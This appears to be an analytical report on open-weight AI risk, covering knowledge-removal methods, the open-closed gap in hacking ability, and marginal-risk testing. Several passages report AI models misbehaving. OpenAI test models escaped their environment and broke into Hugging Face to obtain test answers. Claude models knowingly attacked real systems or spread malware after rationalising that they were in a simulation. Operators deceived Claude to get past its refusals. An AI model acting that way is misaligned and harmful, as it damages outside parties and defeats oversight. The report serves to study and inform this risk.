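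Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, with a tiny model of 26 million parameters. They measured the results with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. With the module for stories about aliens in place, GRAM scored 0.99 on those stories. On stories about deadlines, which it was supposed to forget, it scored 0.61. A model trained without those stories scored 0.65, so GRAM matched filtering. But the filtered model had still learned from other topics much of what it needed to predict deadline stories, and the same could happen with dangerous subjects that overlap with useful ones.

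The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module again worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The researchers then retrained each model on the forbidden subjects. GRAM and filtering both resisted this retraining well, while a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model failed almost completely. Developers therefore probably can't use erasure methods to repair models like GLM-5.3 that have already learned the material.

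In the third experiment, on virology, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Once the virology module was removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. This is promising for still larger models, but it is a relative measure. In their post on the work, they acknowledge that larger models remain better at virology in absolute terms. That absolute ability is what matters to a would-be attacker, who could not download the ordinary model used for comparison.

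The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the largest amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say this represents an attacker with limited means, and that anyone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the lost ability, even from a filtered model.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then trains small add-ons on the sensitive subjects, which it can keep private. GRAM did better when several subjects had to be combined. It also removed knowledge more thoroughly than either the add-ons or ordinary filtering when half of the training data was unlabeled, which is closer to real data. A developer that wants only one public version and one restricted version might still find the add-ons good enough.

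Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. The largest GRAM model in the study is about 150 times smaller than GLM-5.2, and the researchers still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any commercial assistant must do. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) applied the underlying technique to models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. However, it added the modules after pretraining and used them to isolate unwanted behaviour. Any dangerous knowledge from pretraining would have stayed in the main part of the model, so the results are little evidence of whether GRAM would work at that scale.

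### What researchers still don't know

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. They involve training data, training methods, tests that account for tampering, staged release, and tracing where models go and how people use them. Several directly concern filtering.

Scale may make it harder to filter dangerous material out of training data. A frontier model is trained on text in many languages, along with images and other material, and a filter that misses a small share of the dangerous documents may still let through enough for the model to learn from. Larger models might also learn a subject from fewer examples, in which case they would need stricter filtering. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

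Another problem is that a model can sometimes work out things that no single document in its training data contains. Researchers don't know when a dangerous ability might emerge from harmless text, or when removing one subject will damage a model's knowledge of another. *Deep Ignorance* found no such damage, but its models were small and weren't trained to compete with the best models of their size.

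Open weights let outsiders retrain a published model and see how quickly the knowledge filtered out of it returns, so they don't have to rely on the developer's claims. They would learn more if developers also described their filters, and Casper and colleagues argue that openness about methods and evaluations matters too.

### Biology may be separable, but hacking may not

Durable safeguards would answer much of the objection to open release. Amodei's main worry about weights is that developers can hardly put guardrails on them, and the July post for Anthropic cited the GRAM research as a possible answer. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio went further. According to the company, he argued in a Wall Street Journal article that the strongest open models should be American and have their dangerous capabilities removed before release. AE Studio helped invent the method, so he has an interest in its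 success, but his proposal would give both sides something. Hospitals and banks could run a strong model that nobody can switch off, and researchers could study it.

Zuckerberg's concern about the balance of power would be harder to address, because the developer and its vetted users would still have the complete model while the public had a reduced one. Somebody would also have to decide which subjects are too dangerous to publish, and he wants that kind of authority spread out. Few people need to know how to make viruses more dangerous, so leaving out only that subject would matter little. The problem would be serious if the public version also lacked skills that people need for their work or defence.

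Cybersecurity is the difficult case, because programmers are among the most important customers for AI models, and a model that understands code well enough to repair a subtle flaw has learned much of what it needs to attack one. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive and defensive hacking as an open problem for filtering. GRAM's result on cybersecurity doesn't resolve this problem. The researchers removed academic papers on the subject, kept a large collection of ordinary code, and measured how well the model predicted the missing papers. They didn't test whether the model had become worse at breaking into computers.

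Another possible obstacle is that a model can get better at hacking through practice after pretraining. GLM-5.3's hacking ability jumped this way, and filtering its pretraining data would not have prevented it. Z.ai could have left out the cyber exercises it gave the model. But a model can also get better at finding software flaws by practising ordinary programming, which developers of coding models are unlikely to give up.

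Even a perfect separation would take the same skills from defenders who rely on open models as from attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers should accept that loss. He told TechCrunch, in remarks that The Next Web repeated, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has good reason to disagree, since it relied on GLM-5.2 after its own break-in.

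## How well does restricted access contain dangerous capabilities?

Papadatos's advice to keep dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models helps only while closed developers can control access to the same capabilities. They can lose that control when another developer publishes a comparable model, or when someone gains access to the capability even though the weights are still private. Nearly all the evidence concerns hacking, and it may not apply to biology.

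### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the capability gap between open and closed models by comparing the newest open models with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as cryptography. A data analyst who knows little about security could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months before it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

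The gap was wider on longer tasks. AISI had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also have no security staff defending them, so they are easier targets than a well-defended company.

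Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October using its own index of cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

Open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model on 3 December. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

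An open-weight model can be close to the best closed models in general ability but far behind them in hacking. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and gets credit for partial progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind closed models on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out.

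Developers can also deliberately limit a model's dangerous capabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reduced this model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. The best open-weight model overall is therefore not necessarily the one that helps attackers most.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

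The figure also depends on when it is measured, because the gap is smallest when an open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one does. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 but did not release it to the public, so this method understates how far ahead the company was.

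Average scores can make a weaker model look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. An attacker who can afford to keep trying may need only one success. At advertised prices, a long run on the network in AISI's July tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

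### What a six-month lead is worth

AISI calls the gap a preparation time for defenders. Suppose that a developer withholds a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and that a similar open-weight model follows in six months. Withholding the model has then bought six months, and their value depends on how many systems defenders repair before they run out:

share of openings closed = share of flaws repaired in time × share of affected systems that install the repairs in time

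Faster repairs can make up for a shorter gap. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found about 10,000 serious flaws by June. If maintainers repair 1,000 of 10,000 flaws a month, they finish 6,000 in a six-month gap. If each flaw affects the same number of systems, and 70% of the affected systems install the repairs in time, defenders have fixed 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the flaws across all those systems. With a four-month gap, they would fix only 28%, but repairing 1,500 flaws a month would bring the share back to 42%.

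The actual interval between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model with similar hacking skills was closer to four months than six. Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It published the weights 11 days later.

The share of systems that install a fix matters as much as the fix itself, partly because a published fix can help attackers. In April, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit flaws that were known but not yet patched. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them in an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an October experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws behind them. It built working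 attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Maintainers who hurry to publish thousands of fixes could therefore increase the risk to users whose updates arrive late.

An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* was most worried about industrial systems and devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners rarely patch them and may not know they have them. A few more months to patch makes little difference to such devices.

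A head start is also less useful if attackers can find the same flaws without the withheld model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that, even without such a model, researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding. AISI observed a similar jump in cyber skills in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic alone could not have decided how long the head start would last.

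### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone on 12 June. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to CAISI, released its weights on 16 June. Within four days of losing Fable 5, customers in almost any country could download a capable substitute that the US government could not switch off.

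The substitute, GLM-5.2, was weaker. CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The order therefore denied foreign attackers a better tool than they could download. But by Anthropic's account, weaker models could already do what the reported bypass allowed, and ordinary customers lost far more than that one ability.

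### How developers lose control

A developer can lose control of a closed model in several ways, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Failure | What gets out | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a customer | Help with particular tasks | Close the account and warn the victims |
| Escape during testing | The model's actions on other people's systems | Stop the test and switch off the model |
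| Distillation | Some of the model's skills, in a competitor's model | Block further copying |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Warn people and secure what remains |

The best-known case of misuse is a 2025 spying campaign. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its trained refusals didn't stop them. They also had working accounts, so Anthropic's customer checks had also failed.

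Attackers can also use AI models without accounts of their own. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Some of the attackers used cheap open models, and others used illicitly resold access to closed models. Resale gets around identity checks because the developer has checked the seller, not the person typing the requests. But the requests still pass through the developer's servers, where monitoring may catch them. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

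A criminal who runs an open-weight model privately avoids that monitoring too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe described criminals managing teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, and worried more about this than about the models Anthropic had withheld.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

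OpenAI had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of attack tasks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies to customers' use. The test environment had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in software connected to the environment, used it to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The company found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond solving the test.

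Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the log, which contained credentials, away from outside companies.

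For supporters of open release, this is close to an ideal example. A closed developer's models caused the breach, other closed models refused to help with much of the investigation, and an open-weight model did that work instead. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and he wanted every defender to have broad access to AI.

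The case is weaker evidence against restricting customers' access. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards, so the breach doesn't show how well they work. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which should prevent some refusals in future, but this came too late for the investigation. A smaller victim might not have had the staff or machines to run GLM-5.2.

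Developers of open-weight models run dangerous tests too, because a developer that skips them will publish weights without knowing what the model can do. The breach is therefore better evidence about the danger of building and testing such models than about whether to publish their weights. It does show that keeping weights private is not enough to contain a model's capabilities, because OpenAI's models did damage at another company while OpenAI still had complete control of the weights.

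Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for an account of what had happened on its side. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short update with the 23 pages Hugging Face had published by late July. OpenAI later released a longer technical report, which lists measures including tighter network controls, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and more centralised incident response.

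### Anthropic's review of its own tests

The breach prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out. The models' instructions said they had no connection.

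The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, but in four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

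Anthropic's later tests justify the caution. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but Anthropic still called the rates "concerning". The two models took these actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This is reasonable for most of the runs, but less so for those in which Opus 4.7 knowingly carried on. It is more troubling that the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic itself did not notice until it went looking in July, about three months after a break-in was recorded in the test logs. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder while the attack was still under way.

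### Skills can leak without the weights

A customer who collects a closed model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, may look like any other heavy user, and banning that customer does not remove what the other model has already learned.

The evidence on how much capability leaks through distillation is indirect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits. Fable 5's filters blocked exploit development, so a model trained on its answers would have had few exploits to learn from. If this is right, restricted access partly contained the most dangerous skill even while other abilities leaked. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

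Closed developers then strengthened their defences against copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argued in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot's improvement of Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies tightened these defences disproves the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The improvement is good evidence against that claim, but Moonshot may still have used some distillation, since the defences may have failed or the company may have collected answers earlier.

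A developer can also build a model with the same skill without copying another developer's model. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 became good at hacking because the company had let it practise. Even if Anthropic had prevented every leak from its own models, it could still have faced a comparable open-weight model in August.

Theft of the weights would be the most complete failure of restricted access. The thief could avoid every filter, check and ban, just as a user of a published model can, but would have good reason to keep the copy secret, so defenders would get none of the benefits of open release. Weights have leaked before, including those of Meta's first Llama model. Anthropic says that no Claude model copied itself out during the company's three incidents. But OpenAI's models moved through part of the company's research network before they reached the internet, which suggests that agents with these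 skills could also threaten the machines that store a developer's weights.

### Detection, bans and time for repairs

Control over access let Anthropic stop the 2025 spying campaign from continuing on its servers. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the accounts it identified, and informed victims and the authorities. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer could have seen the requests. The victims would have had to find the intruders themselves, and Anthropic's test incidents show how easily victims can fail to do so.

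A ban does not stop a determined group from moving to an open-weight model. By AISI's measurements, such a model was 6 to 10 months behind on hacking in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by the summer of 2026. As the gap shrinks, a ban hinders an attacker less. Detection keeps more of its value, because a warning helps a victim whatever the attacker does next. But a developer can count only the misuse it has found, so the number of cases it publishes is weak evidence of how many it missed.

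Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps would have achieved little if the weights had been public.

By late June, there was already disagreement over whether withholding Mythos Preview had gained useful time. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) took this to mean in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer keep such capabilities from malicious users.

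Uren had a good case about finding flaws, but the argument came too early for building complete attacks, since a month later Kimi K3 could not finish any of the 41 exploits in the joint test. Open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks only with GLM-5.3. Defenders therefore had about four and a half months in which the best downloadable models were clearly worse at building them. Fasano and colleagues cite the flaws that Glasswing's partners found as the benefit of this head start, but the public gained only where systems had been patched by 25 August.

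## How can the added risk of releasing weights be measured?

GLM-5.3 ended the head start that Mythos Preview had given defenders, but that doesn't show how much harm its release made possible. Attackers already had other models, as well as hacking tools that long predate them. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on how hard testers try to make the model dangerous and on what they compare it with.

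### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from the way security specialists plan for attacks. Its 25 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies such as Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of people who did not consent |
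|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools that help find flaws | People have long used Photoshop, and an older bot on Telegram made over 100,000 such images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws | Online platforms can take images down |
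| 4. Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no attackers who had succeeded at this with open models | Users had adapted open models to depict specific people, and several cases had caused clear harm |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Language models also improve defenders' tools | Nobody can withdraw the models, but platforms can act against versions made for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones have strong safeguards |

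Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the search for flaws and considerable for the images. Hackers already had good tools, and so did defenders, while the image models let people with little skill make pictures that had once taken some expertise. Released weights cannot be recalled in either case, so that does not explain the difference. Kapoor and colleagues also warned against treating cybersecurity as a single threat, since writing malware, for example, needs its own analysis.

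The team then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence for the fourth step, the added risk. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but an attacker may find the same information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues said only that the incomplete studies did not show that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong.

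Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for hacking now looks less sound. It assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 supplies some of the evidence for step four that was missing in 2024, although it was not a real attack. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, so this weakens their estimate more than their method.

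Most experts accepted the method quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal from November, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The proposal also notes that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can retrain the model later.

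The first step in measuring the added risk is to specify the attacker, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers often don't. Zhang wants them to state the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they begin testing. A model that gives a government laboratory no extra capability may help an amateur a great deal, so two studies of the same model can reach different results just because they are based on different attackers.

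### How OpenAI made gpt-oss more dangerous

Evidence of added risk has to be about the model an attacker could make, which may be more dangerous than the one the developer publishes. Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often a model refused harmful requests. Since refusals are easy to train away, those reports were of little use for judging the risk from a modified copy. Worst-case testing is meant to assess that risk. Testers remove the model's safeguards, strengthen its dangerous skills, and then measure what it can do.

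OpenAI estimated the risks of releasing gpt-oss's weights before it did so in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for the answers the trainer wants.

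They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. After that they strengthened it separately in two fields:

- *Biology.* The model practised using a web browser and trained on collections of biology questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
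- *Cybersecurity.* The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It could use a terminal and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

For comparison, the team used o3, which was closed, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also had scores from human experts for several of the biology tests.

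In biology, the strengthened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models. On four more tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Testing the released version can be misleading. On questions about the stages of making a biological threat, that version scored zero because it always refused, while the strengthened version scored higher than the human experts.

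The cybersecurity training achieved little. The strengthened model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still trailed o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing tools or stopping too soon, rather than from the hacking itself. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching through downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

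OpenAI compared these results with the thresholds in its safety framework. It had rated o3 below the "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The strengthened gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so it too appeared to fall below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. The findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model, alongside judgements about threats and available safeguards. A High rating was a real possibility, because OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

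Several weaknesses in the study affect its answer in different directions. The team did not strengthen the other open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, for example by training it on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from its data. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Some scores were uncertain by several points, which could easily hide a small real difference between two models.

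### Thinking Machines tests Inkling

When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful as a test before release. The American company Thinking Machines later ran a related but lighter test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in July 2026.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company's own staff examined dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. They paired those harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, which shows whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. Four outside organisations then received early access:

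- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out capabilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

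Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. Even then, they performed comparably to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, but called finding a model no more capable than others "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or how easily it can be customised, could make existing dangerous skills easier to use.

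Thinking Machines brought in more outsiders than OpenAI had for its study, and they covered a wider range of dangers. But Thinking Machines only trained a model to comply, while OpenAI also trained its model further to make it more capable. Skipping that step might not have mattered much for hacking in 2025, since OpenAI's extra training barely helped. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill a year later came from further training of an existing base model, which suggests that the step could matter now. An attacker with enough money might do something similar to a published model, and a test that removes only the refusals would not account for that.

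The company's post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close "comparable" is. OpenAI published enough numbers for outsiders to disagree with its interpretation.

A reassuring result for one model may not hold for its larger successor. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured dangerous capability with and without safeguards in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with size because the larger models had more dangerous capability for their safeguards to hold back. Thinking Machines accepts that it will have to change its approach as its models near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious retraining as necessary for any worst-case assessment of open weights.

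### The baseline decides the answer

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked whether their models went beyond other models that people could already download. A different comparison can give a different answer even if every test score stays the same. The figures that Z.ai and Anthropic published for GLM-5.3 can support opposite conclusions:

| Task and comparison | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What the release seems to add |
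|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, against the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.5% | 83.3% | Almost nothing |
| Taking full control of programs, against the open-weight GLM-5.2 | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 | A new capability |
| The same, against Mythos Preview if attackers could use it | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 | Nothing |
| The same, for an attacker shut out of Mythos Preview | 4 of 100 | No access | A new capability |

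The last two rows use the same closed model and differ only in whether its restrictions work. Kapoor and colleagues accepted comparisons with restricted release but warned researchers not to assume that a closed model is safe, since users can get around its safeguards too.

OpenAI's biology comparison made the strong assumption that attackers can get o3's full help. It used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who jailbreaks the model or splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. If attackers can get that help, gpt-oss gives them little that is new. But if o3's safeguards stop most of them, gpt-oss gives them something they could previously get only from other open-weight models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI had this distinction in mind when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", as reported by The Next Web. The fair baseline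 is probably somewhere between these two cases, namely what a persistent attacker can get from a closed model despite its refusals, delays and bans.

The right baseline also depends on who is making the decision. A single developer cannot withdraw other developers' weights, so it makes sense for it to take existing open-weight models as given. A government rule for all developers, however, would affect the models that each developer uses for comparison. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's releases made the risk added by gpt-oss look small, and gpt-oss can do the same for later models. If every developer had restricted access, the first open release with the same biological skills would have added much more risk.

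Time is part of the comparison as well. Suppose that a developer publishes a model today, and that someone else would have published an equally capable one in five months anyway. The release then adds five months of danger, and a rough estimate is:

added harm = extra harm per month × months until an equivalent model would have appeared

AISI estimated in July that open models trail the closed frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, so an open release that catches up might bring the danger forward by that much. This assumes that the release doesn't also speed up competitors, who can study the published model and build on it.

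Comparing models' capabilities misses some of the added risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open model that scores no higher than its rivals could therefore still make a closed product easier to attack. This would matter most when a company publishes a model closely related to one it still sells, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

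### How seven acceptable releases can nearly double the risk

Comparing each model with the latest one has another weakness. Here is an example with invented numbers. Set the risk from existing open-weight models at 1, and let a rule allow each new release to exceed the previous one by 10%. If seven releases in a row use the full allowance, the risk becomes:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

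The risk has nearly doubled, although every release passed. If seven different companies made the releases, each could truthfully say it had added little. The increase can happen quickly, since Z.ai alone published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 ten weeks apart. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because when scores are uncertain by several points, testers may report a real increase of 10% as no clear difference.

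Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their study of gpt-oss and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not add up to a high risk unnoticed. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 1.5 would allow the first four releases, which raise the risk to about 1.46 (1.1⁴), and block the fifth, which would raise it to about 1.61.

The example leaves out improvements in defence, the fifth step in Kapoor and colleagues' framework. If defenders reduced the risk by 5% after each release, it would be about 1.36 after the seventh (1.045⁷). Whether risks accumulate therefore depends on how quickly people improve defences, such as by patching software or strengthening public health systems. For the same reason, a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be acceptable later, as Thinking Machines points out.

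A fixed limit works much better if it binds every developer than if each developer adopts its own. If one developer ignores the limit and publishes a model at 1.7, another that withholds a model at 1.6 may achieve very little, because attackers can download the first. The second developer can then reasonably argue that publishing its own model would add little marginal risk.

### Who has to prove what?

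Both sides of the July 2026 dispute said that decisions should rest on evidence. The letter published by Nvidia praised rigorous evaluation and asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei's reply for Anthropic asked for mandatory testing before release. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is missing or unclear, as it usually is. The letter's standard allows a release to go ahead until someone demonstrates harm, whereas Amodei's requires the developer to produce evidence first.

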